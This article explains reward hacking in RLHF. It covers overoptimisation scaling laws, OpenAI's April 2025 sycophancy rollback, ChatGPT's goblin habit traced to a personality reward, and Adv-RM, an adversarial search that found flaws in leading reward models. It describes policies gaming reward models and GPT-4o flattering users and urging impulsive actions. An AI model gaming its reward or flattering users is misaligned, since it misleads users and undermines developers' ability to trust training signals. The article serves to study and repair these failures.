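# Finding and Repairing Reward-Model Exploitation in RLHF with Adaptive Adversarial Search

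## How a policy comes to exploit its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Training uses far more answers than people could rate, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then use its predictions instead. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The policy is the language model that learns from these numbers.

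A reward model estimates how much people would approve of an answer, and training can pass its errors on to the policy. When the reward model scores some kind of bad answer too highly, training either pushes the policy towards such answers or does nothing to remove the ones it already gives. In both cases, the policy gains or keeps high reward for behaviour that people would not approve of. This is reward-model exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

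### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Most later pipelines follow the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to build it from GPT-3. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The SFT model already answers in roughly the right manner, and the rest of the pipeline starts from it.

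In the second step the contractors ranked the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

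P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.5 and response B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. If they chose B, training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, and no particular score marks an answer as acceptable. The loss also covers only the responses in the data, so the reward model's scores for any other response are extrapolations.

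The third step needs no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual objective in compact form. Training maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's responses y, of

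R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving.

This objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for the analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β), which is the SFT model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.05 in its training runs. At that value, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another gains on it by a factor of e², about 7.4, and one that scores a full point higher gains by a factor of e²⁰, almost 500 million. Real training stops well short of this ideal but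 moves towards it, and it favors higher-scoring responses even when the reward model scored them too high by mistake.

RLHF mostly uses two algorithms to train a policy against a reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward of each sampled response with a separate value model's estimate and clips the update so that no single step changes the policy much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model, samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each reward against the mean and spread of that group. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both are policy-gradient methods and learn from responses that the current policy has just produced. Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws n responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest score.

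### Drift and unpenalised harm

Reward hacking includes two failures that arise differently but are often conflated. The first is drift. Early in training, the reward model's score and true quality rise together. Then, as Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, further optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, and quality falls while the score still climbs. This stage, called overoptimisation, typically produces padded, repetitive or needlessly cautious answers. Bukharin and colleagues attribute it to out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference pairs, the reward model will keep adding points for length well beyond any length it has seen, and the policy will grow wordier until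 people no longer want to read its answers.

The other failure occurs when the policy already gives some kind of harmful answer and the reward model does not penalise it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARES* that reinforcement learning with such a reward model keeps reinforcing the unsafe behaviour it should remove.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, taking sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) as their example. They proved that optimisation increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated, among the starting model's own responses, with the exponential weight e^(R/β). In a made-up example, the starting model endorses a false belief in 10% of its answers, all endorsing answers share one score, and all correcting answers share another. If the two scores are equal, the ideal policy still endorses the belief 10% of the time, so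 a reward model can do damage just by failing to favour correction. If correction scores higher by β, the share falls to 4%. If agreement scores higher by β, the share rises to 23%, and if it scores higher by 2β, to 45%. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They trace the gaps to raters who favour answers that agree with them, which fits OpenAI's trouble with flattery in ChatGPT.

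The boundary between drift and unpenalised harm is not sharp, because under the exact solution above, every response of the final policy had some probability before training. The two differ in how common the behaviour was at that point, and this affects which remedies work. Stopping early, raising β or combining several reward models can slow drift, since each limits how far the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. None of them reliably removes harmful behaviour that was already common before training. The KL penalty even works against removal, because it keeps the policy close to a model that has the behaviour.

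### The gold-and-proxy experiment

The classic measurement of drift is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Detecting a small decline in true quality takes a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a model. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called it the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and measured the gold reward as optimisation proceeded.

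In both cases it rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fit:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a captures the early gain, and b the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning curve fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. The team fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (the natural unit of information), and it successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

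Larger proxy reward models did better. With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of a fit all sizes. With a larger proxy, the gold reward therefore peaks higher and after more optimisation. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter policy benefited less from optimisation than the smaller one, but the divergence at which its gold reward peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same.

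RLHF relies heavily on the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. In their experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve the gold reward it achieved at a given distance. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

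The experiment can miss unpenalised harm because it treats the gold model as right by definition and detects only the proxy's errors relative to it. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend is a further source of overoptimisation, which their setting leaves out. A fault that the raters themselves reward, such as flattery, would have counted as quality. The curves are also averages over prompts, so a serious harm on a small share of prompts would barely change them.

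### What later experiments changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In both their theory and their measurements, the attainable gain is roughly the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 nats of extra divergence before the policy risks overoptimisation. They tested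 the law by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed policy, so applying it to a PPO run is still an extrapolation.

Other work suggests that true reward does not always fall as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) lists four possible courses: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on the errors at the very top of the score range, according to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026), which assumes that a score is true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, drawing more samples keeps helping. If extreme errors are somewhat more common than a bell curve allows, the gain levels off at a point still above random choice. If they are much more common, as in heavy-tailed distributions, the highest scores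 eventually carry no information about quality, and the selected answer is no better than a random one. It can even be worse than random when the reward model is least reliable on the worst answers.

On real data, Gui and colleagues found few declines. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all the failures were in code generation. In a separate mathematics test, reward models given both question and answer showed no statistically supported decline up to 256 samples. When the team hid the question from one of them, its best number of samples dropped from 64 to 4, and by 256 samples the share of correct answers had fallen 6 percentage points from its peak. These results are encouraging for best-of-n at ordinary sampling budgets, but they are weaker evidence about rare errors because the 65 combinations had only 32 responses per prompt. Gui and colleagues also stress that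 a pool of samples cannot show whether larger budgets are safe.

### Why good accuracy does not rule out exploitation

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held out of its training data. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for this, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and measures how often the reward model scores the preferred one higher. Its four parts are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). The safety part includes both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should not. Its successor, RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues), has 1,865 prompts, most of which pair one right response with three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time on those prompts instead of 50%. Leading reward models score at least 20 points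 lower on it than on the original.

Such scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-N sampling much better than in PPO training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16. With PPO, very weak reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 gave nearly the same result. Some of the top scorers also trained poor policies because they started from a different model than the policy did, even when both were fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs an accurate reward model, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that, among the best reward models of 2024, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF.

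Newer reward models show the same pattern. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write out a verdict on two stories instead of returning a score. Those that reasoned before the verdict agreed more often with a gold model on held-out pairs, but those that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In the main comparison, the policy trained with the reasoning reward model reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reward model had received no special training. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

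Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks outputs in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every output correctly can still do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one, although a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n. Policy-gradient training also needs scores that differ enough to learn from. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly but provides very little training signal.

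That explains slow learning, but exploitation happens because accuracy is averaged over typical responses while optimisation selects untypical ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but wrongly gets a top score, and the reward model is otherwise perfect. Two randomly drawn responses include exactly one such response about 0.2% of the time, so accuracy on random pairs is still 99.8%. If we instead draw 1,000 responses and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that none of them is bad is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chosen response is bad about 63% of the time. With best-of-16 this happens only 1.6% of the time, so good results at that setting offer little reassurance about stronger optimisation. Gui and colleagues prove the general version. If two reward models behave alike except in the top fraction δ of their score range, the difference in the quality of the selected answers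 is at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)^N, where N is the number of samples. The flaw therefore has little effect until N approaches 1/δ.

This problem is not specific to best-of-n. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) relates a learned reward's average error on its data to the resulting policy's regret, which is how much less true reward the policy earns than the best possible one. The paper proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which the reward model attains that error and the optimised policy still has high regret. This can happen because the average gives little weight to mistakes on responses that are rare in the data, while the policy can learn to produce those responses often. The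 paper also shows that similar problems persist when training penalises moving away from a reference policy, as RLHF does.

The best safety score that Malik and colleagues report for a leading reward model is 96.9%, which means it misjudged about 14 of the 450 safety prompts, and the benchmark reveals only the errors that its own prompts trigger. Random testing is a poor way to find the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single example of a one-in-1,000 error, a tester must draw and check about 3,000 responses, and for a one-in-a-million error about 3 million. The policy finds these errors sooner because each update builds on the scores of earlier responses. A tester can similarly use an adaptive search, which chooses new attempts based on the outcomes of earlier ones and so concentrates the checking where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The alternative is to run RLHF and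 time how long exploitation takes to appear, which Bukharin and colleagues call the only reliable measure of a reward model's robustness so far. That requires a full training run plus human evaluation, and can still miss small misalignments.

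## Two reward signals exploited in ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

OpenAI has described two cases in which its reward signals gave ChatGPT an unintended habit. In April 2025, an update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In the other case, ChatGPT kept putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. This was mostly harmless, but it lasted through several generations of models between late 2025 and spring 2026. Almost everything known about either case comes from OpenAI, which has not published the reward signals or their weights.

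### The update of April 2025

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI updated the model every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning for these updates combines several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. What the policy learns depends on all of the signals and their weights.

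The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people sometimes give it to an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not explained what the primary signal measures, or how it turned users' clicks into scores for responses that no user had seen.

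The update also included changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher training data. OpenAI usually tests such adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a frank answer starts with a total reward 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts the lead by 0.2. After any single change the frank answer still leads by 0.3, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1. With β at 0.05, the exact solution from the previous section would favour the frank answer by a factor of about 400 after one change and the flattering answer by a factor of about 7 after all three.

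### Why the update shipped

OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although the people most exposed to a flattering model are ordinary users asking for advice.

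OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on it. The test had no independent standard like Gao and colleagues' gold model.

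The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good evaluation results and satisfied users, and launched the update. A week later, it called this the wrong decision.

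The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

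### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first explained the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer account that followed, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

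*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for never promising to stop using binary user feedback as a reward. It proposes using such feedback only for assessment. That would stop the policy from learning directly to collect thumbs-ups, but it would not have been enough in April, when user feedback was also used for assessment and was misleading.

To reduce sycophancy in its next major model, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline result is less convincing because OpenAI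 did not say whether the test used a different grader from the one used in training, and a policy can learn to satisfy a particular grader. The measurements on real traffic do show that the improvement extended beyond a fixed set of prompts.

### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

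A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. A new analysis found the creatures concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

This did not yet show that a reward was at fault. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality called for playful language and asked the model to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world, so some mentions of goblins were to be expected. But mentions seemed to grow with each release, which made OpenAI suspect its training. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of other outputs for the same task. The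 reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That figure is the share of datasets in which the creature words were associated with a higher score. OpenAI has not published how much higher the scores were. The difference need not have been large, because optimisation magnifies small gaps in reward.

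The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or the playfulness it was meant to encourage, since answers with goblins may be more playful throughout. OpenAI could have separated the two by editing the creatures out of some answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so. The correlation that Shapira and colleagues describe is enough for the habit to grow in either case. The distinction matters more for the repair, because a reward that favours playfulness in general could produce another verbal habit once the goblins are gone.

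### How the habit reached other settings

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without that personality. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. If, say, the share of Nerdy samples mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 6%, the share of other samples might rise from 0.03% to about 0.09%. Both rates would triple, but the habit would still look specific to the Nerdy personality because goblins would remain much rarer in the other samples.

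Part of the spread probably happened within reinforcement learning itself. The same network answers under every system prompt, so an update made under one prompt can change what the model writes under another. But OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that runs through its training data:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. Reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in the policy's rollouts, the responses it writes during training.
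3. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the examples, goblins included, and so makes the habit stronger.

The loop could not have arisen in this form with InstructGPT, whose fine-tuning examples came from human contractors. The loop also lets a habit outlast the reward that produced it, since goblins in old rollouts can affect a new model even if no reward still favours them. Because the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities, a model that mentions goblins more often before reinforcement learning will tend to mention them more often afterward, unless the reward now penalises them.

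OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This is good evidence that the data contained the material for the loop. OpenAI has not measured how much of the increase came from reused data and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

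### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Both measures help, because a model could learn the habit either from old rollouts or from new ones scored with the old reward signal. However, the filter catches only words that someone has already identified, and extending it to frogs would mostly remove good examples.

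These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked much more like a goblin.

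Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt there that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains that the text was in a file OpenAI had put on GitHub as part of the public code for Codex. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction. The GPT-5 system card, discussing flattery, had likewise described system prompts as easy to change but more limited in their effect than further training.

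### What a search before training could have found

In both cases, people noticed odd behaviour before OpenAI traced it to a reward signal. A search of the reward signals before training would have been more likely to catch the flattery than the goblins, because OpenAI already knew flattery was a risk. Testers could have written a frank and a flattering answer to each of a few hundred questions and checked which the reward scored higher. They would have needed to test the full combination of signals with its final weights, since each change looked harmless alone, and to judge quality by a standard other than user approval. Such a test could have shown which way training would push the model, but not how far.

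The reward for goblins would have been harder to find than the reward for flattery. Nobody suspected it, so the search would have had to propose possible biases itself, as some automated methods now do. It would also have needed enough answers mentioning creatures to compare, and these may have been scarce before training made them common. Even then, a reviewer might have seen nothing wrong, because a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI remarks. The fault appears only when the same joke recurs across many answers, which can't be detected by a reward model that scores one answer at a time or by a person comparing two answers to one prompt.

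Inspecting the Nerdy reward could not have shown how far the habit would spread, because the spread depended on how the policy generalised to prompts where the reward did not apply. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon, at least without more powerful AI. For now, developers have to measure the spread as it happens. OpenAI did this by counting mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt, but only after it knew which word to count.

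Counting unusually frequent words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data might also have revealed the mentions of creatures before the model learned from them. More general methods are in development. Ai2, the institute behind the open Olmo language models, describes a technique by the company Goodfire that uses preference data to predict, before a full training run, which behaviours training will strengthen or suppress. Goodfire has tested it on Olmo, both to trace a known fault to its source and to look for changes in behaviour that nobody had thought to check for.

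OpenAI has also tried to rely less on luck to find problems after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how reasoning models can read real conversations and detect from people's responses that a model has done something wrong. This could well pick up complaints about overfamiliarity, like those that led to the first goblin count. It is less suited to detecting flattery, because many people who received flattering answers in April 2025 were pleased with them.

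## Searching for responses the reward model overrates: Adv-RM and REFORM

An automated search for a reward model's errors must recognise overrated responses without a human reader. Adv-RM checks the reward model against a second one. REFORM generates responses from a policy whose answers it can assume are good or bad, then keeps the good ones that the reward model scores low and the bad ones that it scores high. Both methods add the responses they find to the preference data and retrain the reward model. Unlike ARES, they don't also repair the policy.

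### Adv-RM's attacking policy

Bukharin and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, trained a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and writes responses to ordinary prompts, and reinforcement learning changes it in the same way as it would change any other policy. The difference is in the reward, which combines the scores of two reward models. R₁ is the target of the attack and R₂ is the check. After both have been put on a common scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the attacker receives

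R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. To earn a high reward, a response must therefore look better than average to the target and very bad to the second model. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, three made-up responses would fare as follows:

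| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 10 = −9.0 |
| Gibberish that only the target overrates | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 |
| Gibberish that both models score low | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 − 25 = −26.5 |

The last row uses C = 25. The paper's appendix sets C to −25, but in the printed formula that would turn the penalty into a bonus and give the third response 23.5, more than the successful attack. The paper also states that C should make the second case always worse than the first, so the sign in either the formula or the appendix must be wrong, and C is meant to impose a large penalty.

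λ is large because two reward models can give different scores to a response that both rate well. If λ were 1, a response scoring 3.0 on the first model and 0.5 on the second would give the attacker a reward of 2.5, the same as the successful gibberish in the table. With λ at 10, the reward is −2.0, so the attacker has to look for responses that the second model scores badly.

Bukharin and colleagues collect the responses that the attacker writes during its training and keep those that pass two tests. The target must score the response above the threshold, and the response's value of R₁ − λR₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If those values followed a bell curve, about one ordinary response in 40 would pass the second test. The team keeps only extreme cases because small disagreements between reward models are mostly noise, while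 very large ones usually mean that the response is bad. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the correlation between R₁ − λR₂ and true quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses.

### Three reward models and three flaws

The team attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. An attack succeeded if the target model preferred the attacker's response to another response but a judge preferred the other one. Four people rated 50 pairs of responses for each method. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, judged attacks on 128 prompts, and their preferences counted only if they stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

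| Target | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Simpler attacks did much worse. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded in 13–20% of cases according to the human raters, and training a policy against the target for three times the useful number of steps succeeded in 18–24%. The second result is a little surprising, since Adv-RM is meant to prevent overoptimisation. In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues found that the overoptimised policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so plain overoptimisation is a slow way to collect clear errors.

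The human ratings are the best evidence in the table, although with 50 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for the two Nemotron models. The 24% in the last column probably reflects the judge's limitations more than the attack's. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may mislead model judges too, and this judge belongs to the same Llama family as the reward model under attack. A developer who relied on this judge alone would have concluded that the 70B reward model was fairly robust.

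Adv-RM found a different flaw in each reward model without anyone suggesting what to look for. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model gave unexpectedly high scores to text without punctuation. A person would notice any of these problems at once, but none is an obvious thing to test for. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. A list of known attacks is therefore of little use for checking a new reward model, and each new model needs its own search.

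An ablation in a synthetic setting, with a gold reward model in place of the judges, shows which parts of the method matter. An attack counted as successful only if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded in 93% of cases. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% without the unequal weights, and zero without the threshold. The table above suggests why the threshold matters so much. Without it, gibberish that both models score low would earn −1.5 + 20 = 18.5, almost as much as a real attack, and gibberish is far easier to write.

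### Retraining on the attacks

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues turn each attack into a preference pair. The rejected response is the attacker's, and the preferred response is one from the starting model that the target scored above average. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs, without human labeling, to the original preference data, retrains the reward model from scratch, and then trains a new attacker against it. The team stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded.

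The repaired reward models made RLHF more stable. With real preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, a policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic setting, the gold reward peaked only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that it fell less afterwards. This is useful in practice because developers have no gold reward they can use to decide when to stop training.

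Policies did best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 adversarial examples. They did worse with more, and a third round of adversarial training barely helped. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the attacks resemble one another. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat whichever trick gets the highest reward, so many of its examples may well show the same flaw.

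The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, where the overall score rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Scores rose on hard chat and reasoning and fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. A developer choosing between the two reward models by overall score would consider them nearly equal, even though one supports more than twice as much training.

In this set-up, two rounds of Adv-RM triple the computing time of conventional RLHF, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Conventional RLHF takes 32 GPU-hours to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 192 for the attacker, as many as for the policy, and 32 for the new reward model.

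### Ensembles and the errors that reward models share

An older way to use disagreement, which takes less compute, is to train several reward models with different random seeds or different parts of the data, and combine their scores while the policy trains. The combined score can be the mean, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three reward models give a piece of gibberish 2.0, −1.0 and −1.0, and a decent answer 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to write the gibberish. The mean puts the decent answer ahead, by 0.5 to 0, and subtracting one standard deviation widens the gap to 0.42 against −1.41.

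Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. In their synthetic comparison, Adv-RM did at least as well as both kinds of ensemble, and with real preference data it gave the most stable training of all the methods. Given the correlations above, this may be because subtracting the standard deviation penalises all disagreement, including small disagreements over ordinary responses, which carry hardly any information about quality. Adv-RM uses only extreme disagreement. It also produces a single reward model, whereas every member of an ensemble must score every response in training.

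The strongest competing method was RRM, ahead of both ensembles. It adds responses from other prompts to the preference data and needs no attacker. Training with Adv-RM was still clearly more stable than with RRM, and the two methods can be combined.

Ensembles and Adv-RM both miss errors that all the reward models share, because those errors produce no disagreement. If the raters favoured flattery, two reward models trained on their ratings will both overrate it. A flattering answer that scores 1.5 with each would give Adv-RM's attacker a reward of 1.5 − 15 = −13.5, so training teaches the attacker to avoid the shared error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. They reduced this risk in the attacks on the three leading models by using a separately built reward model as the check. In the synthetic experiments, the two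 reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so both could have learned any misleading pattern in it.

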